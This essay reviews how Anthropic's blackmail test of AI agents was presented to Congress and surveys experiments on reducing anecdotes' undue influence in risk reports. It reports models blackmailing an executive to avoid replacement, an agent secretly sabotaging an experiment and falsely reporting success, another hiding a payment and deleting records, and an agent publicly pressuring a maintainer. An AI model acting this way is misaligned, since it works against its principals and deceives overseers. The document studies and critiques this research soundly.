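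Clark told Dunn not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it, and suggested studying Chinese models for the same behaviour. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better. Zvi agreed with Clark's call for openness but noted that it didn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. He also thought Clark was holding back how serious the situation was. Clark could have given a more informative answer by saying that none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone when they faced neither replacement nor a conflicting goal, and that nobody had yet reported a real case.

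| Account | Identified a test? | Said other options were closed off? | Gave a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety report | Yes | Yes | 84%, with its conditions |
| Fortune, May 23 | Yes | Yes | "Most" scenarios |
| PC Gamer's headline | Only through the word "rollouts" | No | 84%, without its conditions |
| Clark's testimony | Yes | No | "Some scenarios" |
| Krishnamoorthi's question | Yes | No | No |
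| Dunn's question | Yes | No | No |

The press was only partly to blame for the missing details. Dunn was quoting from one of Clark's own newsletters, and Krishnamoorthi mentioned an earlier meeting with Clark. Both members knew they were discussing an experiment, but they lacked the facts they needed to judge how much they could conclude from it about AI systems in ordinary use.

Clark used the test to support two policies, federal testing of AI models and tighter controls on exporting chips to China. It supports the first fairly well, because the behaviour was found only when someone looked for it. Its connection with the second is weak, because Clark said that the United States could manage such a risk at home but not in China, and the test compared models, not countries' ability to manage them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of runs and Qwen3-235B, also Chinese,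 in 9%, both less often than Claude Opus 4. These lower rates do not show that the Chinese models are safer, since the researchers had tuned the scenario to Claude. The blackmail story added little to Clark's separate evidence for his view, such as DeepSeek's failure to publish a safety-testing policy.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that what members had heard that day had probably "scared the hell out of" many of them. By then they had also heard about killer robots and a race to superintelligence, so their fear can't be attributed to the blackmail test alone. Johnson concluded that the United States had to win the race. He asked where to put data centres, and later whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Fear had made the subject urgent for him but had not made him more cautious about building the technology.

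### "Visceral enough to land with people"

In 2026 a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told Gideon Lewis-Kraus of the New Yorker that the point of the test was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team member wanted the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals to be salient to people who "had never thought about it before".

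This is one employee's account, given months after the hearing, and it may not describe everyone's motives. The June study's stated purpose was different, to find risks early enough to prevent them, though researchers can have both aims. Still, the employee was unusually frank about choosing a finding partly for its effect on readers.

A result meant to persuade can still be true, but its purpose gives readers a reason to ask how the researchers arrived at it. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in nearly every run, so the transcripts were not rare cases picked from many runs. The researchers had instead revised the scenario beforehand until models misbehaved. A legislator would therefore need to know how many situations they tried.

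A finding can be memorable without coming from such a search. Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office. The model made payments to an account it had invented, sold metal cubes at a loss, and insisted that it had visited a supplier at an address that belongs to the Simpsons, the cartoon family. This was an ordinary task with real customers, so it is better evidence of how such a system handles everyday work. But people find the story funny, so a researcher who wanted legislators to feel the danger of AI would be unlikely to choose it.

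### The criticisms from the UK AI Security Institute

Summerfield and colleagues had already criticised this kind of research in 2025. They compare it with the studies of ape language and argue that it often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, rests on unclear theory and describes models in language suited to human minds. They add that not every criticism applies to every paper, and the blackmail study withstands some better than others.

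The June study reports rates for 16 models, so the charge of relying on anecdotes does not fit it well. The charge fits later accounts of the study much better, since the version that reached Dunn included the anecdote but not the rates.

The study also had a control condition, in which the models learned of the affair but faced neither pressure. None of them resorted to blackmail, which rules out the possibility that they do so whenever they come across a secret. A second control, which kept the threat of replacement but gave the model an honest way to object, would have been just as useful. The safety report says that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred such options, but it gives no percentage to compare with the 84%. That figure would have shown readers how much of the behaviour depended on having no honest alternative.

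Summerfield and colleagues mainly object that the researchers who ran the blackmail study may have created the behaviour they were looking for. A model told to pursue a goal, then given only an unethical way to achieve it, may simply be following instructions. The menacing plot then makes an ordinary result look sinister. They imagine a model told to recommend one dessert, which then learns that another is better. It might waver between the two, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

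The June results partly test this explanation. GPT-4.1 used blackmail in 80% of runs with an assigned goal and in none without one, as expected if it was following instructions. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 86% of runs without an assigned goal, so instructions to pursue a goal can't explain most of its behaviour. It also used blackmail in 37% of runs where it was directly ordered not to use personal affairs as leverage, though in those runs the order conflicted with its assigned goal, as in the dessert example.

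Another possibility is that the model was playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to hurt anyone offstage. If the comparison holds, a model that responds to a dramatic plot may behave quite differently in an ordinary office. But an AI agent playing a blackmailer could still do harm if it had access to a real email account, because the victim would receive a real threat.

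They also object to phrases in Anthropic's study such as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". This wording takes for granted that the model has intentions. Its effect on readers may be small, at least at first, since Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording hardly changed people's views of AI in one sitting. But people who read Hou and colleagues' warning about catastrophic risks then described AI in more human-like terms themselves, so alarm may encourage people to treat AI systems as persons.

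The word "blackmail" has the same problem because it normally implies intent. "A conditional threat to disclose personal information" would be more neutral, but many readers would need a moment to work out the harm.

### Do contrived tests give early warning?

Defenders of such tests argue it is better to discover a dangerous behaviour in an invented company than in a real one. Anthropic says it runs the tests for this reason, and that AI systems become more likely to encounter a similar situation as more people use them for more tasks.

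How much an early warning is worth depends on how often the situation would arise:

expected cases = number of agents in use × chance that an agent meets such a situation × rate of blackmail in that situation

If companies use 10 million agents and one in a million meets a situation like the one in the test, a blackmail rate of 96% would produce about 10 cases, and a rate of 84% about 8. If one agent in 10,000 met the situation instead, there would be 960 cases or 840. This hundredfold change affects the total far more than the difference between Anthropic's two headline figures does. The test measured only how often agents resort to blackmail once they are in the situation, not how often the situation arises.

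Defenders can point to a later event outside the laboratory. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recount how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Like the models in the test, it used a person's reputation as leverage.

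The incident makes it harder to dismiss the 2025 test as fantasy, but it does not show that the test predicted what happened. The agent made a public attack rather than a private threat, and Lynch and colleagues do not suggest that anyone had threatened to replace the agent. The incident also does not show how often such behavior occurs. Still, an official who had heard of the blackmail test would have had a reason to ask, before the incident, what an agent should be able to publish without a human's approval.

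Some defenders go further and say that researchers should accept weaker evidence that models scheme when the harm could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of a conclusion should not affect how one judges the evidence for it. A legislator can agree with them, consider the evidence weak, and still vote for a rule. Suppose a monitoring rule costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if agents are prone to coercion in ordinary use. The rule is worth having if the chance of that is above 2%, so a legislator who puts it at 5% has reason to vote for the rule.

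### Should researchers make risks vivid?

The member of Anthropic's team also justified the test by saying that policymakers will not pay attention to an abstract risk. Some of the experiments in earlier sections support this. People underrated a disease when they found its symptoms hard to imagine, and they remembered stories longer than statistics. A legislator who has never pictured an AI system working against its owner may give the possibility no thought, which is also a misjudgement.

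But state legislative offices were about as likely to engage with expert information on AI as with a story about it, so those experiments do not show that a frightening story is the only way to get attention. Dunn and Krishnamoorthi, who raised the test at the hearing, were already familiar with AI. Dunn read Clark's newsletter, and Krishnamoorthi was working on a bill about advanced AI. The test gave both of them something to ask about, but nothing in the transcript suggests that it introduced either of them to the subject.

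A vivid example can also draw attention to the wrong question. The test showed what a model might do with an executive's secrets when it faced replacement. Dunn asked about his own bank details, although the test did not involve a model acting against its ordinary users. If he concluded that his computer was likely to do this, the story had influenced him too much.

A more generous reading of Dunn's question draws on the philosopher Sabine Roeser, who argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people notice moral aspects of a risk that a calculation of probability and harm leaves out. These include whether the people exposed to the risk agreed to it and whether others get the benefits. People are giving AI agents access to private correspondence, and those mentioned in it have no say. Dunn's unease may have been a response to this problem, which a table of failure rates would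 not have shown.

Roeser's argument is a good reason not to strip all feeling from a report, but it does not help anyone estimate how often a harm will happen. Emotions can also mislead people about moral questions. In the mock trials, photographs of a dead woman moved White jurors less when the woman was Black. Emotion can help a legislator notice that something deserves moral attention, but she still has to ask whether she would feel the same about a similar case.

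Teachers and doctors often choose examples because they will move people, usually without harm. The case is different when the person choosing also wants something from the listener, as Anthropic did when it asked Congress for particular policies. But Anthropic was also publishing an embarrassing result about its own product, which a company interested only in sales would have kept to itself.

A reasonable test of a vivid example is whether it would still persuade a reader who knew how and why it was chosen. The June study disclosed that the researchers had searched for harmful scenarios, and it explained why they had limited the model's options. The wish for a visceral example became public only in 2026, after the hearing. A legislator who knew all this in 2025 could still have concluded that the government should test AI models, but she would have had less reason to worry about her own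 computer.

If every model had accepted its replacement, the test would have made a poor story, and members of Congress might never have heard of it. Researchers can make such omissions less likely by committing in advance to tell policymakers the result of a test, whatever it is.

### Later models and new case studies

Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has made substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in the original blackmail tests. In their 2026 study, they look for new failures in models from six developers, again in simulations. They say the aim is to find "concrete anchor points" for abstract dangers, so that developers and evaluators can measure similar failures and build safeguards. This is still an argument for using concrete examples, but it is meant for readers who can repeat the tests.

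In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional AI laboratory worked on an experiment it had objected to. In the first transcript Lynch and colleagues present, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the experiment, reported success, and admitted the change only when asked directly. The model interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, in a single run.

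Twenty runs per model leave a lot of uncertainty. A result of 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and 0 out of 20 with a rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues say the numbers cannot be used to rank the models, because they had searched for failures in some models more than in others. The output in 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs also included a remark that the model might be in a test.

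In a less dramatic case, GPT-5.5, acting for the founder of a failing company, sent investors a payout figure that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and later removed the record of the payment. It refused only when he asked it to falsify the board's minutes. In another run, it warned the investors without telling him. The first run is closer to obedience than to scheming, and Summerfield and colleagues consider harmful instruction-following much less worrying than a model with malign goals of its own. But the investors would still be misled. An official responsible for financial fraud might learn more from this case than from the blackmail test, although it involves no threat or struggle for survival.

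The new study meets some of Summerfield and colleagues' demands. It gives a frequency with a margin of error alongside the sabotage transcript, and the researchers have published their transcripts. One of its five authors works at the UK AI Security Institute, as Summerfield and colleagues did when they wrote their critique, so the dispute is not simply between a company and a government body.

Publicity has made the original test less useful, because AI models learn from internet text, which now includes many accounts of the blackmail scenario. Anthropic's 2025 safety report describes a similar, earlier case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from a previous experiment, probably because it had trained on the published transcripts. Clark recommended in his testimony keeping some national security tests out of public view so that developers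 could not game them.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a method of prompting models to reason about ethics, reran the published scenarios. Every model clearly refused to leak the company's documents. In the blackmail scenario, some answers hit their length limit, but their reasoning had already rejected blackmail. These refusals could mean that the models have become safer in general, or only that their developers trained them to handle this particular story. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

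## Which remedies have worked when tested on readers

A legislator who hears about the blackmail test may remember the story without ever learning how often the blackmail occurred or under what conditions. Printing the rate beside the story is easy and might help. Researchers have tested this and several other remedies, mostly on people choosing a medical treatment, judging a defendant or comparing audit firms. A few of the remedies help, but telling people to ignore what they have just heard, as courts routinely do, usually doesn't.

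A remedy can improve people's judgements without reducing the influence of a vivid story. For example, readers might rate a treatment 4 out of 5 when they see only its success rate, but 3 when they also read about a patient it failed. A chart that raised these ratings to 4.5 and 3.5 would make the success rate more convincing, but the story would still lower the rating by a full point. A chart that changed them to 4 and 3.8 would remove most of the story's influence. To distinguish these effects, researchers need four groups of readers, who see the success rate with the story, the chart, both or neither. Many experiments lack at least one of these groups.

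### Showing the rate as an icon array

Readers can picture a story more easily than a percentage. An icon array reduces this imbalance by showing an icon for each person in the statistic, including those to whom nothing memorable happened.

Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, tested the idea on prospective jurors at a Philadelphia courthouse and travellers at Detroit's airport. Participants imagined having angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, and chose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty, a less invasive procedure with a lower cure rate. Everyone saw the cure rates and read accounts from patients. The share of successful accounts matched the cure rates for some participants but not for others. The table shows the percentage who chose bypass surgery in the first experiment.

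| How participants saw the cure rates | Accounts matched the rates | Accounts did not match |
|---|---|---|
| In prose | 41% | 20% |
| With an icon array and a quiz | 38% | 44% |

A misleading set of accounts halved the share who chose the bypass when the rates were in prose, but made no reliable difference when they were presented with the array and the quiz. A second experiment tested the two aids separately. The quiz had no effect, but the array raised the share who chose the bypass from 27% to 40%.

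A larger study was less encouraging. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) told people about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients with chronic headaches. Some participants also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches persisted. The trial's results already included Jamie as a failure, so the story added no new evidence, but it still lowered people's ratings of the treatment in three successive experiments.

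The third experiment, with 1,539 people, included groups given Jamie's story, an icon array, both, or neither. The story lowered ratings of effectiveness by 1.49 units on the statistical model's scale, and the array raised them by 1.02. But the story lowered ratings just as much when people saw the array as when they didn't. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the array could have removed up to about a third of the story's effect.

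The rise from 27% to 40% in Fagerlin and colleagues' second experiment may therefore have happened because participants saw the cure rates more clearly, not because the stories influenced them less. Their first experiment is harder to explain this way, because the array and quiz hardly changed the choices of people who read stories that matched the cure rates. Fagerlin and colleagues' participants also compared two treatments, which an array makes easy, while Line and colleagues' participants judged only one and already knew that it usually worked. Line and colleagues also circled one figure in the array to show that Jamie belonged to the trial, and the circle may have kept people's attention on the failure.

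Janssen, Goldwater and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Information Visualisation and Anecdotal Evidence*, found that an array can change how effective people think a treatment is without reliably changing their willingness to recommend it. They asked 56 Australian medical students about an imaginary pill for heart disease. Without an array, students rated its effectiveness at 3.09 out of 5 if they read no story, 2.68 after a story of failure and 2.55 after a story of success. With an array, all three ratings were between 2.91 and 3.05. But the success story made students less willing to recommend the pill, and the array did not reliably change that. It is odd that a success story had this effect, and perhaps the students distrusted a report that relied on a testimonial.

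In their last experiment, Line and colleagues gave 1,408 people several pages of real patient information about epidurals, a test for the human papillomavirus or the hormonal coil. Some first read about a patient's bad experience, copied from an online forum or an existing leaflet. These stories still had an effect, though a much smaller one than Jamie's, and icon arrays made little difference. Part of the effect may have been reasonable, since the stories described side effects as well as disappointment.

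### Choosing examples in proportion

People tend to treat a set of examples as a representative sample, so a report can mislead them even if every story is true. If the stories show each outcome in proportion to how often it happens, what readers remember will give them a roughly accurate impression.

In a direct test of this remedy, with cure rates given in prose, matching the patient accounts to the rates raised the share of readers who chose the bypass from 20% to 41%. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, describes earlier experiments by Peter Ubel with a similar result. In one of them, however, people who read no patient accounts were the most likely to choose the bypass, at 58%, so adding stories moved people away from the choice they tended to make on the statistics alone.

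News audiences also respond to the mix of examples. In 1994 Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt played people radio reports that gave the share of the public holding an opinion and then quoted individuals. Listeners' estimates of public opinion followed the individuals more than the stated share. That year Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann varied the examples in a magazine report on carjacking. People who read about victims who died, a very rare outcome, thought carjacking was a more serious problem than people who read about more typical cases did.

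Writers may also try to balance an example by adding one from the other side. Line and colleagues added a story of successful treatment to Jamie's story of failed treatment, but this did not consistently help. A treatment that works for 87.3% of patients has about seven successes for every failure, so telling one story of each still makes failure look far too common.

Showing examples in proportion to how often they occur is impractical for rare harms. A report on a system that fails once in 1,000 runs would need 999 uneventful transcripts alongside the alarming one. A writer could instead disclose how she chose the example, but *Anecdotal Bias in Capital Allocation Depends on Anecdote Similarity* gives reason to doubt that readers will use this information to judge how much weight the example deserves. Participants divided an imaginary budget between two business projects, one of which had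 clearly better statistics. Some also read about a similar project whose outcome went against those statistics. They sensibly gave this story weight only if they thought it relevant, but they ignored information about how the researchers had sampled the stories, which implied that they should rely on the statistics.

### Stating frequencies with a denominator

Readers often react to the number of bad events and neglect the total number of cases. A frequency such as "3 out of 1,000" gives them both numbers. Frequencies also help with arithmetic. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that students solved 46% of Bayes' rule problems stated in frequencies, compared with 16% of those stated in probabilities.

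But readers can see a denominator and still not use it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects American audit firms and publishes reports listing the deficiencies it finds. In *The impact of anecdotal data in regulatory audit firm inspection reports*, Wainberg, Kida and colleagues (2013) asked managers and other business professionals to act as audit committee members and evaluate two audit firms from such reports. The researchers varied both the number of deficiencies and the number of audits inspected.

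The number of audits matters because a firm with six deficiencies in 60 audits has twice as many deficiencies as a firm with three in 10, but a third of the rate. Participants judged firms largely by the number of deficiencies, as if they had ignored or underweighted the number of audits. At the time, the board's reports on small firms stated how many audits it had inspected, while those on large firms did not. Wainberg (2010) studied the same problem in a dissertation, *An Investigation into PCAOB Reporting Deficiencies*, and concluded that stating the number as the small-firm reports did was ineffective. Of all the documents in these experiments, the inspection reports most resemble an AI incident report, since both describe failures in detail and may mention the total number of cases only in passing.

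Stating a risk as a frequency can also make it more frightening. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, surveyed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about discharging patients from a psychiatric hospital. In one comparison, some clinicians were told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, while others were told that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. Of those given the frequency, 41% would have refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% of those given the percentage.

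Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the images the two phrases evoke. "20%" suggests one patient who will probably do no harm, while "20 out of 100" makes readers picture 20 violent people. Both groups had the same evidence, so at least one of them reacted wrongly, but the experiment cannot show which, and the percentage may have made the risk too easy to dismiss.

A follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists suggests that the effect depends on where people work. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, compared frequencies with percentages, and vivid descriptions of the violence with bland ones. Frequencies and vivid descriptions each made psychologists more cautious, but only those in forensic facilities, perhaps because they find it easier to picture a violent patient. By the same reasoning, an official who handles fraud complaints might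 react more strongly to "20 out of 100 users" than a colleague in another department.

The choice of denominator also affects how risky something seems. In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi reported that people rated a disease as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice as high. Writers can avoid this effect by using the same denominator throughout.

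Slovic and colleagues found a related problem in clinicians, who gave lower estimates of a patient's chance of violence when the answer scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities. The effect persisted when the researchers asked for frequencies instead of probabilities, and when they taught the clinicians how to make such judgements.

Using several formats may be safer than relying on one. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested different ways of describing a defendant's risk on 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of that study for practitioners, advises expert witnesses to give numerical estimates along with a full plan for managing the risk, so that jurors do not overestimate it.

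### Removing emotional and evaluative wording

Praise and blame can influence how readers feel about an event before they have weighed it. A writer can remove them and keep the facts. When Musolff and colleagues did this with stories about companies, the lingering effect of irrelevant stories shrank, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the remedy works.

Research on vaccination supports the same conclusion. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* describes an experiment that separately varied how emotional and how detailed patients' stories were. Highly emotional stories had more effect on how risky people thought vaccination was, while richer detail made no difference. If this holds for other subjects, a writer could leave out descriptions of anguish and keep the sequence of events and technical details that readers need to understand an incident.

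A calmly worded story can still sway readers, though. Jamie's story was mild by the standards of internet forums. Jamie's headaches, tiredness and poor concentration persisted, which was frustrating because they made it hard to play with a young daughter. The story mentioned no side effects and did not condemn the treatment, yet it offset much of the influence of a trial with 1,000 patients. Line and colleagues did not test a version without the frustration and the daughter, so their experiment cannot show how much those details contributed.

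Removing emotion also has a drawback when the emotion is informative. If a report describes a victim's ruin in the language of a software log, readers may underestimate the harm.

### Warnings, corrections and instructions to disregard

Courts have long asked people to set aside information they have already heard. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) divides judges' instructions about evidence into two kinds. An instruction to disregard tells jurors to ignore something they should not have heard. A limiting instruction lets them use evidence for one purpose but not another, such as judging whether a witness is honest but not whether the defendant is guilty. Both rely on jurors being able to control how evidence affects them.

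In the 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago found that telling jurors to disregard information could increase its effect. Mock jurors awarded an average of $33,000 in damages when the defendant had no insurance and $37,000 when they heard that he was insured. When the judge also told them to disregard the insurance, they awarded $46,000.

Later experiments have not always found such a reversal, but they have seldom found that the instruction works. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

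Two theories might explain the failure. One is that trying not to think about something keeps it in mind, especially when a person is also following a complicated case. The other is that people resent being told what they may consider, and give the forbidden evidence more weight to assert their freedom. Neither describes a reader who simply thinks the evidence is true and relevant, as jurors often have good reason to.

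The content of the explanation seems to matter. In a 1997 study by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, a judge excluded a wiretap recording either because the police had obtained it illegally or because it was unreliable. Mock jurors convicted more often when the reason was illegality. They were apparently more willing to disregard evidence that might be false than evidence the police had obtained illegally.

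Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, combined this idea with three others. Mock jurors read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence, and they also learned of an old conviction that the judge ruled inadmissible. The researchers tested every combination of four aids on 322 people:

- The defence lawyer questioned the prosecutor's motives for mentioning the conviction.
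- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors wrote advice to help future jurors disregard such evidence.

No single aid had a reliable effect. The chance of a not-guilty vote was 60% with all four aids and 48% with none. In a second experiment with 624 people, the odds of convicting were about 1.5 times as high for jurors who received only the standard instruction as for those who received the whole package.

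Sandberg and colleagues call this early promise, which may be too generous. The second result reached significance only in a one-tailed test (p = .049), which ignores the possibility of an effect in the other direction. A conventional two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .10, and the comparison of all four groups found no reliable difference. The old conviction also had almost no effect on verdicts, so there was little influence to remove. Jurors with the package convicted least often, even less than jurors who never heard about the conviction. The package may simply have made people doubt the prosecution, since the defence lawyer's speech suggested that the state's case was weak.

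Outside the courtroom, corrections work better when they replace the false explanation with another one. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message attributed the fire to paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the messages also offered arson as another cause.

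Warnings can help in the same limited way. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang reported in 2010 that people relied less on retracted information if someone had explained beforehand, in detail, that people tend to keep relying on such information. A general reminder that news reports sometimes contain errors was less effective. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative explanation worked better than the warning alone, but the retracted information still had some influence.

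### Arguing against the story and thinking like a scientist

Readers may neglect statistics because they think their task is to understand a person or an event. In 1984 Henri Zukier and Albert Pepitone gave people a base rate and a description of an individual, and asked them for a prediction. People asked to think like scientists used the base rate more than people asked to think like clinicians trying to understand the individual.

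James Wainberg and his colleagues turned this finding into an aid for business decisions. In *Stories vs Statistics*, Wainberg (2018) asked managers and other people with business experience to choose between investments when the statistics favoured one decision and an anecdote favoured another. Despite their experience, participants gave the statistics too little weight and so made worse decisions. Encouraging them to approach the task scientifically reduced the bias.

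In an earlier working paper, Wainberg, Kida and Smith (2010) tested two aids, the scientific approach and counterargument, in experiments on investment and auditing. Both reduced the influence of the anecdote. The summary of the 2018 version mentions a benefit only from the scientific approach, so the evidence for counterargument is weaker. Wainberg and colleagues' 2013 study of inspection reports found that two simple aids helped people take the number of audits into account when stating the number alone had not.

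These results are encouraging because the participants resemble board members more closely than students do, and because the remedies cost almost nothing. But the remedies may not work as well elsewhere. In *Effects of judgmental orientation*, Dennis tried to show that people's approach to a task changes how they use different kinds of evidence. A pilot study found the expected pattern, but it was only marginally significant in the main study.

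Asking readers for counterarguments seems to work because it gives them a specific task. In another experiment from 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Each side still favoured the evidence it liked when asked to be as fair and objective as a judge, but not when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. An official reading a test result could similarly ask herself whether she would have found the method convincing if the model had behaved well.

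The accounting experiments tested these aids where the statistics were better evidence than the anecdote, so an aid that led people to discount every anecdote would have looked like a success. Yet one transcript from a randomly chosen run can be strong evidence, and one reproducible failure can prove that a system is capable of that behaviour. To find out whether an aid improves judgement or only makes people dismissive, researchers would have to include some anecdotes that should change readers' minds.

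### Deciding on criteria or estimates first

A vivid case can change the standard people use to judge it. After a dramatic hearing, a committee that meant to ask how often a system fails may ask only whether it could fail. Writing down the question beforehand might prevent this.

The best evidence comes from research on hiring. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose a police chief. Participants tended to decide that the male candidate's qualifications, whether street experience or education, were the ones that mattered. When they had to commit to criteria before learning the candidate's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This shows that prior commitment can stop people from changing their criteria to suit a candidate they favor, although the study concerned bias from gender and not from a story.

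Promising to ignore evidence is a weaker commitment because it gives people no standard to apply instead. In the study by Sandberg and colleagues, jurors who made this promise were not reliably less likely to convict unless they also received the other three aids.

Recording an estimate beforehand does not seem to be enough either. Line and colleagues asked every participant in their headache experiments to rate B-12 injections before reading anything, and Jamie's story still lowered the later ratings. They did not include a group that skipped the first rating, so the story might have had even more effect without that rating. Musolff and colleagues' participants knew the correct starting point was 50% and still moved away from it after an irrelevant story.

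A written estimate may be more useful to other people than to the person who wrote it. If a board member puts a risk at 10% before reading an incident report and at 60% afterwards, a colleague can ask what in the report justifies the change. But the board member may defend the 10% out of pride, even when the report gives good evidence for a higher estimate.

### Strength of the evidence and who took part

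None of these experiments used AI content, and none recruited legislators or government policy staff. The business professionals who played audit committee members most resemble the readers of AI risk reports, followed by the clinicians who decide whether a patient is too dangerous to release. The trial with local officials and zoning briefs combined a narrative with simple graphics, but it measured how persuasive each brief was, not whether the graphics kept readers from giving the story too much weight.

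The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the experimental evidence that they reduce undue influence. Removing evaluative wording and deciding on criteria first have had few direct tests, but they rank above the last two remedies because experiments have found that those two don't work when used alone.

| Rank | Remedy | Main result | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examples in proportion to outcomes | Doubled the share choosing the treatment with the higher cure rate; impractical for rare harms | Prospective jurors, airport travellers, news audiences |
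| 2 | Icon array beside the story | Made the rate more convincing; weakened the story in two smaller studies but not in the largest | Prospective jurors, airport travellers, medical students, online volunteers |
| 3 | Thinking like a scientist or arguing against the story | Reduced the bias in accounting decisions; less clear elsewhere | Managers and other business professionals |
| 4 | Correction with a substantive reason or another explanation, or a detailed warning | Reduced the influence but did not reliably remove it | Mock jurors, readers of invented news |
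| 5 | Removing emotional or evaluative wording | Promising but imprecise | Online volunteers, readers of vaccination stories |
| 6 | Deciding on criteria or estimates first | Removed gender bias in a hiring task; little direct evidence for stories | People choosing a job candidate, mock jurors, online volunteers |
| 7 | Frequency with a denominator, on its own | Readers neglected the denominator; frequencies sometimes increased alarm | Business professionals, forensic psychiatrists and psychologists |
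| 8 | Bare instruction to disregard | Did not eliminate the influence across 48 studies | Mock jurors |

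## Presenting an AI incident so that readers can weigh it

A reader who thinks scientifically about an alarming transcript will want facts that only the report's writer has, such as how many conversations the testers ran before they got it and whether the previous model did the same thing. The writer can usually add these facts in a few sentences, and they often change how much the example proves.

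### What to put beside an example

An AI risk report that uses an example should also give:

- how the writer found the example and why she chose it
- how many trials, users or cases it came from
- the rate, with its uncertainty
- a comparison, such as an earlier model, a person doing the same task, or ordinary use
- whether the situation was real or constructed, and what the testers did to bring it about
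- how severe the harm was, or would have been outside a test
- what nobody knows yet

The information readers most need about an example depends on the claim it supports. If the example is meant to prove that something can happen, readers mainly need to know how the testers produced it. If it supports a claim that a product has become more dangerous, they need a comparison with the product's earlier behavior.

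The most important of these facts belong in the same paragraph as the example, because people will copy that paragraph without the rest of the report. Anthropic's safety report explained that in one test its model could avoid replacement only through blackmail, but members of Congress discussed the test without that detail.

### Guidance from statisticians and AI evaluators

Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues published "Five rules for evidence communication" in *Nature* in 2020. According to Freiberger and Thomas (2023), in *Be clear, be trustworthy*, the rules are to inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate against misinformation. Inoculating readers means warning them about a likely misreading before they meet it.

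The first rule is hardest to follow for a writer who thinks legislators are neglecting a serious risk, because she may feel that persuading them is the whole point of writing. But she can recommend a policy openly in one part of a report and still describe the evidence elsewhere as she would for a reader who opposes that policy. The rule does forbid choosing an example for its emotional force without saying so.

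Freiberger and Thomas also pass on British government statisticians' advice to put the range in brackets after the main figure, and to design charts that make sense without the surrounding text in case someone reuses them. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, although some writers worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less.

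Standards for reporting AI tests are newer and narrower. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for testing whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Under their checklist, a developer publishes a sample question with the model's response, the number of questions and runs, a measure of uncertainty, and a human baseline or a reason for not having one. The developer also states what result would disprove its conclusion and reports any notable disagreement about what the results mean. The summary checklist has no item on how the developer picked the sample question.

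In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that software can mark. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invites comments from people who produce or use test results, including procurement specialists. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and making only claims that the evidence supports.

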